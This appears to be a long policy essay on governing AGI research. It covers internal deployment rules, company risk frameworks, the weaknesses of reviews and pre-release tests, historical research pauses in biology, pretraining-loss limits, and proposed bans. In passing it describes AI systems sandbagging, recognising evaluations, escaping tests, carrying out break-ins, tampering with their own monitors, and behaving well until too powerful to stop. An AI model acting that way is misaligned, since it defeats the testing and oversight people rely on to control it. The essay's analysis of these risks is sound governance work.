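It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a system that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that it could, unless the company developed and used the system solely for scientific research. Research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act. A company might therefore describe six months of automated AI research as science. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this exception should not apply when the research speeds up the development of commercial models. It also describes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the most explicit attempts to cover internal use.

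The invented company would have obligations during training if it planned to sell its system in Europe. A developer has to notify the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and signatories of the Code agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The company's obligations would be much less certain if it kept the system in American offices and never sold it. European officials might then have little power over the use that worries the reviewers most. SB 53 would be more likely to apply, but it would mainly require the company to explain its precautions.

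### Company frameworks and acceptable risk

Developers had begun writing rules for themselves before these laws. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and notes that Anthropic and Google had similar ones. OpenAI tested its models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously, which included doing AI research. It rated each area from low to critical and used the highest rating as the model's overall rating. This was sensible, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at persuasion. The overall rating determined what OpenAI could do with the model, including whether it could release it.

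The invented company's system would probably get a high rating for autonomy, because the company is building it to do AI research. A framework that restricted only public release would let the company use the system internally in month 19 despite that rating. The company's framework therefore needs a separate limit for wide internal use.

In all these arrangements, developers have most of the say over how much risk is acceptable. Under the European Code, they set the limits for judging their own estimates, although the AI Office can demand further safeguards. SB 53 can punish a company for breaking its framework, but this gives the company a reason to make the framework easy to follow. Suppose the invented company published a limit of 5% for the risk of extinction. It could use the geometric mean of its reviewers' estimates, 2.2%, and declare that it had passed, yet its limit would be about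 500 times the highest limit that Hansson found for lethal risks.

A public body should set the limit on acceptable risk, and say how to treat a wide range of estimates, before anyone estimates the risk. If the same people set the limit and estimate the risk, they can adjust whichever number is easier to change.

### How reviews go wrong

Stock phrases are the easiest warning sign to spot. An assessor can copy a sentence into the review of a completely different project and see whether it still makes sense. "We take safety seriously" would still make sense there, but "two engineers who do not use the system can switch it off within a minute" would not. A polished review can still be wrong, but a company that can offer only stock phrases has probably not done the assessment.

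A long record without a refusal is harder to interpret. Stanford's panel supported all of its first 41 proposals, but its purpose was to improve projects, and the funder had already removed the weakest. By the statistical rule used for the supervised tasks, 41 approvals are consistent with a panel that would refuse up to about 7% of such proposals. An assessor should look at what changed between the first plan and the approved one, because a panel that approves everything and changes nothing has no effect on the research.

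Reviewers may also be lenient with people who pay them. A consultant who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to describe a serious problem as an area for improvement, even if nobody asks them to. University panels face a milder version of this, because professors have to keep working with the colleagues they criticise. Stanford kept the first round of comments anonymous and had the panel's chairs handle the later discussions. When the founders evaluated their own scheme, they brought in outsiders to interview the researchers, and one founder, a dean who supervised some of the people involved, did not analyse the data. The invented company could pay a fixed fee to a regulator, which would choose the reviewers and protect their right to publish.

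Companies can also move the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a company promises to stop if its system takes more than one serious unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks. The system takes three, and a week later the company publishes a narrower definition of "serious". Reviewers could detect this by comparing the dates of test results and revisions. A simple remedy is to apply any looser rule only to the next system.

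The effective threshold can also rise without anyone rewriting it. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks has a section on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than others. Such comparisons save work, but small increases in risk can compound. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last and reviewers consider that similar enough, a 2% risk will grow to about 5.2% after ten models. Reviewers should compare each new model with the same early model.

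The most serious omissions may be effects on society as a whole, because people find it easier to write about hazards they already manage. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an earlier British trial in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their research. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, and nobody mentioned future effects on society. Magnus saw a similar omission at Stanford, where a team developing wearable robots had carefully protected its volunteers but had not considered the privacy of later users.

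Even a good panel tends to find the harms it already knows about. The seven most common risks that Stanford HAI reports don't include loss of human control or concentration of power. Their absence may be reasonable for university projects on education or medicine, but it would be a bad sign in a review of the invented company. The company's assessor should go through the full register and give a reason for every effect left out.

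### What tests before release cannot show

Much of a model's review depends on tests, and Häggström thinks the current approach to testing is fundamentally broken. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, while users will come up with many more. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release.

Test results can be trusted only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, among the capabilities it was still looking for ways to test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which makes its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

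Häggström also objects that testing is a form of deployment, because the testers have to use the model. If it were dangerously persuasive, they would be the first people it could manipulate. The invented company could reduce this danger by having a second team, which never talks to the model, interpret the results.

A failed test can still reveal a danger, so he goes too far when he calls the procedure strictly speaking useless. But if the invented company's system passes every test by the end of month 18, the reviewers should approve only the first stage of internal use, and that approval should lapse on a fixed date unless they renew it.

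## Deciding whether research itself may be restricted

If the reviewers refuse even the first stage of internal use, or the company rejects their conditions, somebody needs the authority to stop the work. None of the existing procedures clearly gives that authority to a public body. Before taking it, a government has to answer people who think nobody should restrict research at all.

### The case for free inquiry

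The classic defence of open discussion is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong about it, although every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. He considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgements whenever they raise taxes or go to war. He answered that people can trust a belief enough to act on it only if everyone has been free to criticise it and nobody has refuted it, so a government that forbids criticism of a belief loses its reason to trust it.

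A government that thinks AGI is too dangerous may be wrong, and it needs research to find out. If it banned every experiment on how advanced systems behave, it would also ban those that could show whether control is easier or harder than it feared.

Mill added that a false opinion often contains part of the truth, and that people who never hear a true opinion challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and may forget what it means.

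Defenders of science make further arguments, which Philip Kitcher sets out and then criticises in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). One is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Another is that nobody can predict where research will lead. Experiments on breeding fruit flies eventually produced medical genetics, and abstract work on computation led to the word processor and the internet. An official weighing the harms and benefits of that work in the 1930s would have had almost no evidence to use. But harms can be as hard to foresee as benefits, and the argument gives little support to the invented company, which has announced what it wants its system to do.

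Restricting research also risks censorship. Officials who can forbid dangerous research may forbid embarrassing research too, such as a study of flaws in the government's own surveillance software. Mill saw that having censors judge only whether an opinion is harmful doesn't help, because people can be as wrong about harm as about truth.

### When inquiry hurts people who are already worse off

Kitcher thinks some research is wrong even if the researchers treat their subjects well. He imagines a group whose members have worse lives partly because people used to think them naturally unsuited to certain roles. Few still say so in public, but many half believe it. Scientists then propose to investigate whether the old belief was true.

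He gives five conditions under which they should not:

- Findings that seem to support the belief would revive it, while findings against it would change few minds.
- If the belief revived, the group's lives would get worse.
- People tend to overrate the evidence for the belief.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
- The bias is so strong that most people would treat this as near certainty.

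If all five conditions hold, the research is quite likely to hurt the group and has no real chance of helping it. Kitcher suspects that some work on race, sex and ability meets them, though he admits that showing the first two hold would take detailed sociological research. Scientists who do such work often compare themselves to Galileo. Kitcher replies that Galileo contradicted what nearly everyone believed, whereas their claims match what many people already privately suspect.

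Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, answers Kitcher with the philosopher Helen Longino's view that free criticism lets a scientific community overcome its biases. That may be true in the long run, but biased research could harm a disadvantaged group for years before the criticism succeeds.

Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban, because people would assume that the government was hiding an unpleasant truth, and the prejudice would grow. He expects withdrawing public money to fail for the same reason. He doesn't expect the scientists to restrain themselves either, because the bias that makes their work harmful would also persuade them that it was sound.

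His objection to bans is much weaker for AGI. Research on race hurts people by changing what others believe, and banning it changes beliefs too. A system that escaped human control, however, would hurt people whatever they believed about it. A ban on AGI research might still make people suspicious or drive the work into secrecy, but the suspicion would not be the main harm.

Kitcher's more general point is that nobody has a right to free inquiry when its harms fall unfairly on people who are already disadvantaged. This point does apply to AGI. A charity with poor computer security, for example, should not have to bear the harms of a company's research.

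### Is building a system inquiry or action?

Mill defended free opinion, but wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Kitcher shows that science, as inquiry, is hard to separate from technology, as action, because the difference depends largely on what the researcher wants. One biologist clones animals to understand how cells develop, another does it to breed better pigs, and many want both. Researchers also cannot excuse themselves as merely curious if anyone can see how others will use the results.

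A more useful test is whether the work could do harm before anyone decides to apply its results. A paper on a new training method has no effect until somebody acts on it, but when the experiment is to train a large system, running it creates the system. If a company trains a system to find out whether AI can do research, and the system can, the company now has an AI that does research. The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were only trying to measure what their models could do.

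Published code is a harder case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that what the code can do matters when judging the government's reasons for regulating it. The weights of a trained model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are closer to a machine than to an argument, since nobody can read them to learn what their author thinks. An article about the model's training is much closer to speech.

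An article can be dangerous if it contains instructions that let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2024) calls such instructions "recipes for ruin" in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He thinks that if a recipe were cheap, easy to follow and impossible to defend against, the only protection might be to suppress the branch of science that led to it. He knows of no such recipe today, and the possibility of one would not justify censoring ordinary papers on AI.

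### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

Biologists have faced this problem before. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but gave up the idea after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might infect people. Within a year other scientists had made the technique much easier, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice.

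*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter by Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. Some scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

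The pause ended seven months later, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to four levels of risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind airlocks and showering before leaving at the highest. For riskier experiments, scientists would also use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Some work stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

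In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these recommendations into conditions for its grants. Congress never passed a law on the subject. The dangers turned out to be minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the remaining rules with a policy that covers all biological hazards but requires less paperwork for low-risk work.

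Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, concludes that nobody knows whether Asilomar's precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, even though the conference is famous as a success. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Berg and others also noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Grace adds that halving the number of escapes helps a great deal if the organism causes stomach aches, but if the organism would destroy civilisation and escapes happen about once a month, halving them delays the disaster by only another month. The same is true of a safeguard that only makes an AI system less likely to escape in any given month.

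Critics have attacked Asilomar as both too cautious and too narrow. James Watson, who signed the letter, soon decided that the fears were unjustified. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha object in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the organisers left out ethics, biological weapons and the deliberate release of modified organisms. Bitter disputes over modified crops later raised matters the scientists had chosen not to discuss. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so "in private."

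### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

The second case was more divisive. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. Its defenders say it shows which natural strains to watch for, while its opponents fear that an accident could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped these experiments for a year.

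In 2014 staff at an American federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. Neither incident involved altered viruses, but both showed that well-funded laboratories make mistakes. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. NIH soon exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause after the government set up a process for reviewing each proposal. Critics complained that the process was secretive and covered very few projects.

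Stricter US rules for research on dangerous pathogens were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed the deadline by almost 11 months.

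Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy published on 28 July 2026 as based on the potential consequences of the research. It no longer relies on a short list of germs. The government will not fund work that would, for example, make an organism spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body will now review doubtful projects instead of the agencies funding them. Anyone who breaks the rules faces a five-year ban on new federal grants in the life sciences.

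Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long advocated stricter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects the policy to discourage research on infectious diseases generally. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government could not control privately funded work in the same way unless Congress passed a law.

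A law against "research that could contribute to AGI" would have the same fault on a larger scale, since it could cover a university course in statistics.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread almost without limit.

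In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade, so they based their warning on what biologists know about immunity and ecology. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

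The idea gained support quickly. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, an advocacy newsletter, reports broad agreement on a red line around mirror life at a February 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror-life research. But Huxiu notes that no government had yet passed a law against such research, and that scientists disagree about a ban at this stage. The boundary between acceptable and dangerous research is also uncertain, because a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help manufacture drugs but would also be a step towards a whole mirror cell.

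### How AGI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | More dangerous viruses | Mirror bacteria | AGI-oriented research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A small field | Specialist laboratories in several countries | A few groups, working on parts of a cell | A few leading companies and many followers |
| Cost of entry | Low once the technique improved | Moderate | High for now | Very high at the frontier |
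| Commercial stakes | Small at first | Small | Almost none for whole organisms | Enormous |
| Ease of detection | Hard | Hard | Hard | Data centres are visible, but not what runs in them |
| Expert agreement | Broad, with famous dissenters | Sharply divided | Broad on the danger, less so on a ban | Sharply divided |
| Safer substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Harmless stand-in viruses, for some questions | Mirror molecules outside cells | Narrower systems, for some purposes |

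Money is probably the greatest difference. Scientists could give up mirror bacteria fairly easily because nobody was selling them, whereas AGI companies have investors who expect a return. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products made people in the 1970s lose interest in banning recombinant DNA. But Grace found that companies followed the NIH rules more strictly than most universities did, although they weren't required to. That is encouraging for rules about how to do research, but less so for a ban, because those companies could still sell their products.

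How a government can restrict research also depends on who funds it. NIH could control most recombinant DNA research by attaching conditions to its grants. A privately funded AGI developer has no such grant to lose, so a government would need a law, or control over something else the developer depends on, such as chips or electricity. The high cost of frontier development makes either approach easier, because it leaves few developers to monitor.

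### When restriction is justified

In all three cases, people restricted work that could itself harm outsiders in ways that would be hard to reverse. They acted before they had proof, but they could explain how the harm would happen. In the best cases, they restricted particular experiments but not related research, and suggested a safer way to pursue at least some of the same goals. They also had some way to get researchers to comply, even if it was only the researchers' concern for their reputation in a small profession.

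The criticisms suggest two more conditions. People outside the field should help make the decision, and whoever imposes a restriction should say what evidence would lead them to lift it. The developer can then bear the burden of proof without the restriction becoming permanent by default.

The government should not restrict the invented company's plans, forecasts and published arguments, which fail the first test for restriction because they harm nobody by themselves. It should also protect studies of existing models and small experiments on control, because that research is how people would find out if the government was wrong.

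Training an AI system could harm outsiders, but it also provides evidence about the true risk, and developers can limit the danger by keeping unfinished versions contained. As long as containment works, strict conditions on training are easier to justify than a ban.

Wide internal use, from month 19, is much easier to justify restricting. By then the company would be using a product to run its business and build a successor, though it might call this research because the system's job is to make discoveries. How the harm could happen is clear enough, since the system could tamper with its own monitors or with the successor's training. The company could also take the less drastic course of starting with one supervised project.

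The weakest part of the case for restricting research is compliance. In the example of the company and its rival, stopping the company alone lowers the total risk only if its entry would have sped up the race. A government that can restrict both therefore has a much better reason to act than one that can restrict only the more careful company.

Such a government would be justified in forbidding either company to use its system widely in-house until outside testers had found that the company's staff could reliably stop it. The government should also forbid further training if unfinished versions kept escaping from their tests.

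## Choosing between conditions, a pause and a ban

A government that is justified in restricting AGI research still has to decide how much of it to restrict and for how long. Under Steel's efficiency test, it should choose the least burdensome measure that would deal with the danger.

### Five degrees of restriction

| Measure | What it restrains | Who could enforce it | What would end it | Which test supports it |
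|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on publication or access | Who learns a method or uses a model | Developers, journals, export officials | A working defence, or the method becoming public anyway | Proportionate precaution |
| Shifting effort to protection | Where money and staff go | Funders, governments, company boards | Protection catching up with the danger | Expected value |
| Safety conditions | The next stage of a project | A licensing body with outside testers | Passing the stated tests | Van de Poel's conditions |
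| Timed pause | One kind of training or use | Governments, or companies by agreement | A date | The value of keeping a choice open |
| Ban | All work on a defined kind of system | Governments acting together | Proof of safety and public approval, or nothing | Maximin, and collective consent if the public refuses |

Limits on publication impose little burden, but they can hide evidence from people who need it. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's November assessment removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to keep training methods from rivals, but a regulator could still read them in private. Secrecy also does not reduce the danger from the invented company's internal use.

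Differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. One example is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that respects human safety instructions. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to this work in October.

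Protective research can be hard to tell from dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that one safety technique, training models on people's ratings of their answers, arguably made AI reliable enough to sell. It may therefore have sped up the race. Before funding a project as protective, an assessor could ask whether a developer would pay for it just to make its next model more capable. The answer would be no for fixing the security flaws in a hospital's computers, but probably yes for a method that makes AI agents follow long instructions.

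Under safety conditions, a project can continue only if it passes stated tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole field. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

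A waiting period is a weak safeguard by itself, because it ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. Anthropic did not notice the break-ins that began in April 2026 until late July, so even a 60-day wait would have ended before then. The invented company should have to wait until its system passes outside tests.

### Finding a limit that rivals can share

If several companies must stop at the same point, they need a common measure of their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A better model has a lower average loss.

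Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when a model's loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, roughly the uncertainty of a coin flip at every token. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

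The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700 (an invented figure). If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model would seem far more advanced. Companies could avoid this by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens.

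Other problems are harder to fix. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. His figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compare four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

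Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

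Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure matters most for the invented company, because its system could stay within a limit on loss and still transform the company's research. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be good but weaker than other proposals, and would use it only as part of a larger scheme.

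Companies should not set the limits by themselves. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, even if the leader's fears were sincere. Amodei himself says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

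### Proposed pauses and bans

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. No leading developer agreed to the pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he believes another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

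He is probably right about experiments on models, but the letter also asked companies to agree on safety rules and governments to build regulators, and neither task required a stronger model. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI research deliberately, tools that governments could have started developing three years earlier.

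The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", instead of ending on a fixed date. These conditions are hard to apply unless somebody decides who counts as a scientist in the field and how large a majority is enough. A workable version might require approval from four-fifths of an independent panel and then a vote by each participating country's legislature.

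In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary of his bill with Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The definition therefore covers AGI as well as anything beyond it.

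The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research, so by their account the bill would ban AI that people already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, even inside a company, and both reckless and deliberate violations would be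 crimes.

Supporters could reply that the breadth is deliberate, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. That is a good reason to watch for precursors, but not to ban possession of every system that has one. A university scientist might break the law by downloading a model to study how it evades shutdown. The invented company would have to stop in month 1, even though strict conditions could make its training acceptable.

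Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would apply until people had better control of the technology. This is closer to what the invented case requires, because it would restrict the six months in which the system designs its successor. But the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. If the term covered any use of AI in AI research, the ban would apply to the way leading companies already write most of their code. A narrower rule could stop a company from letting a system design or train its successor until outsiders had tested the system and people had approved each major step.

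### What a pause or ban could cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a pause will delay cures, and many people will die who could have been saved.

Suppose AGI would prevent half (an invented figure) of the world's 62 million annual deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 31 million deaths that AGI would have prevented, or about 0.39% of the population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.39 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, it only has to fall to about 9.6%. If it starts at 0.5%, it has to fall by more than three-quarters, which is a lot to expect from a year of research.

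The harm a pause does also depends on what it covers. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to existing models. Their staff could use the time to make those models more secure and help protect critical infrastructure.

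Hendrycks added that leading laboratories other than Google assign few people to healthcare, and that some assign one person or none. Their general systems could still be useful in medicine, but a company that cites dying patients as its reason to hurry should have more than one person working on healthcare.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he worries that authoritarian states might then build AGI first. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that any country that refused to join a ban could expect much faster economic growth than the others, so each would have a strong reason to defect. Bengio describes a discouraging precedent from 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control and the plan failed within a year.

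Bengio rejects the argument from rivalry on the grounds that no country or company is ready to build AI safely. This weakens the claim that winning the race would protect anyone, but it does not address the concern that one unprepared developer is more dangerous than another. Restraining both would address that concern better.

Governments have some means of doing so. Amodei favours talks with China and limits on chip exports, and notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that 400 scientists called for such a regulator in October. However, a hotline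 commits countries to much less than a treaty would, so a country that pauses now should say when it would resume if others did not follow.

A regulator would also need to know who was training which models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued on a conference panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the largest training runs, because inspectors would have to watch a limited number of enormous data centres. Amodei points out that banks already work with government supervisors embedded among their staff.

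But Hodak's objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given system to a third of the previous year's level each year (an invented rate), a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years. A regulator would then have to watch ordinary businesses and universities, and eventually perhaps private homes. Hendrycks's pause has no end date, so he has to explain how he would avoid this. A short pause used to develop safety tests and defences would be much easier to police.

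A pause might also last longer than anyone intended if investors gave up on AI. Sterri and Skjelbred expect money to "dry up" unless investors can expect a profit. Specialists would find other jobs, and a temporary delay could permanently deprive humanity of the benefits of AGI. Under Jones's model, such a pause would be much closer to never adopting AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred also describe the opposite danger. If a government banned the use of advanced AI but not research on it, patient investors might keep funding the work until the ban ended. Companies would then release very capable systems all at once, without having learned from gradual use. Hendrycks's plan reduces both dangers, because companies would stop training larger models but could still earn money from existing ones. Stated conditions for resuming would also help investors plan.

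There is a little evidence that a short delay need not drive investors away. On 30 November Anthropic announced its waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. We can infer little from one morning's prices about how investors would react to a pause of several years.

### Using accidents or unemployment to win support

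Some philosophers doubt that the public will support a ban until AI has visibly hurt people. Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing small accidents could therefore make people complacent and increase the risk of an accident that destroys humanity. These philosophers would use the accidents that do happen to build support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they had fixed, while a very large one might leave nobody able to respond. A dangerous system might also give no warning, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop.

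Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use unemployment than accidents to win support for a ban. If AI took many jobs quickly, angry workers in several countries might force their governments to ban further research. They suggest that campaigners might even support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because slow change would give companies time to calm people down. They concede that this is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines.

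Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing ones that people could be expected to prevent. They also doubt that unemployment would lead to a ban. The Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 19th-century England, failed to stop it. One of the few successes they find is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and AI would be harder to give up if the economy quickly came to depend on it.

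Responding to a harm is morally different from arranging for it. Campaigners who cite the break-ins of 2026 are using ordinary democratic argument. Miotti (2026) does this in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". But campaigners who secretly opposed help for unemployed workers, in order to make them angrier, would be using those workers as tools.

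The workers could hardly consent to a plan that depends on keeping them unaware of it. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that publicity could ruin the strategy. Their comparison with ordinary automation is also weak. People tolerate automation largely because they expect it to benefit almost everyone eventually, and these campaigners would be trying to stop it before it did.

The same distinction applies inside a company. An engineer who finds a flaw in the invented system should fix it and tell the reviewers, rather than leave it in place hoping that a small disaster will change the law.

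### Stay, object, report or leave

Suppose a researcher at the invented company learns in month 17 that the managers plan to start wide internal use in month 19 without outside tests. She thinks this fails every serious standard for an acceptable programme. No law or public body has stopped it, so she has to decide for herself what to do.

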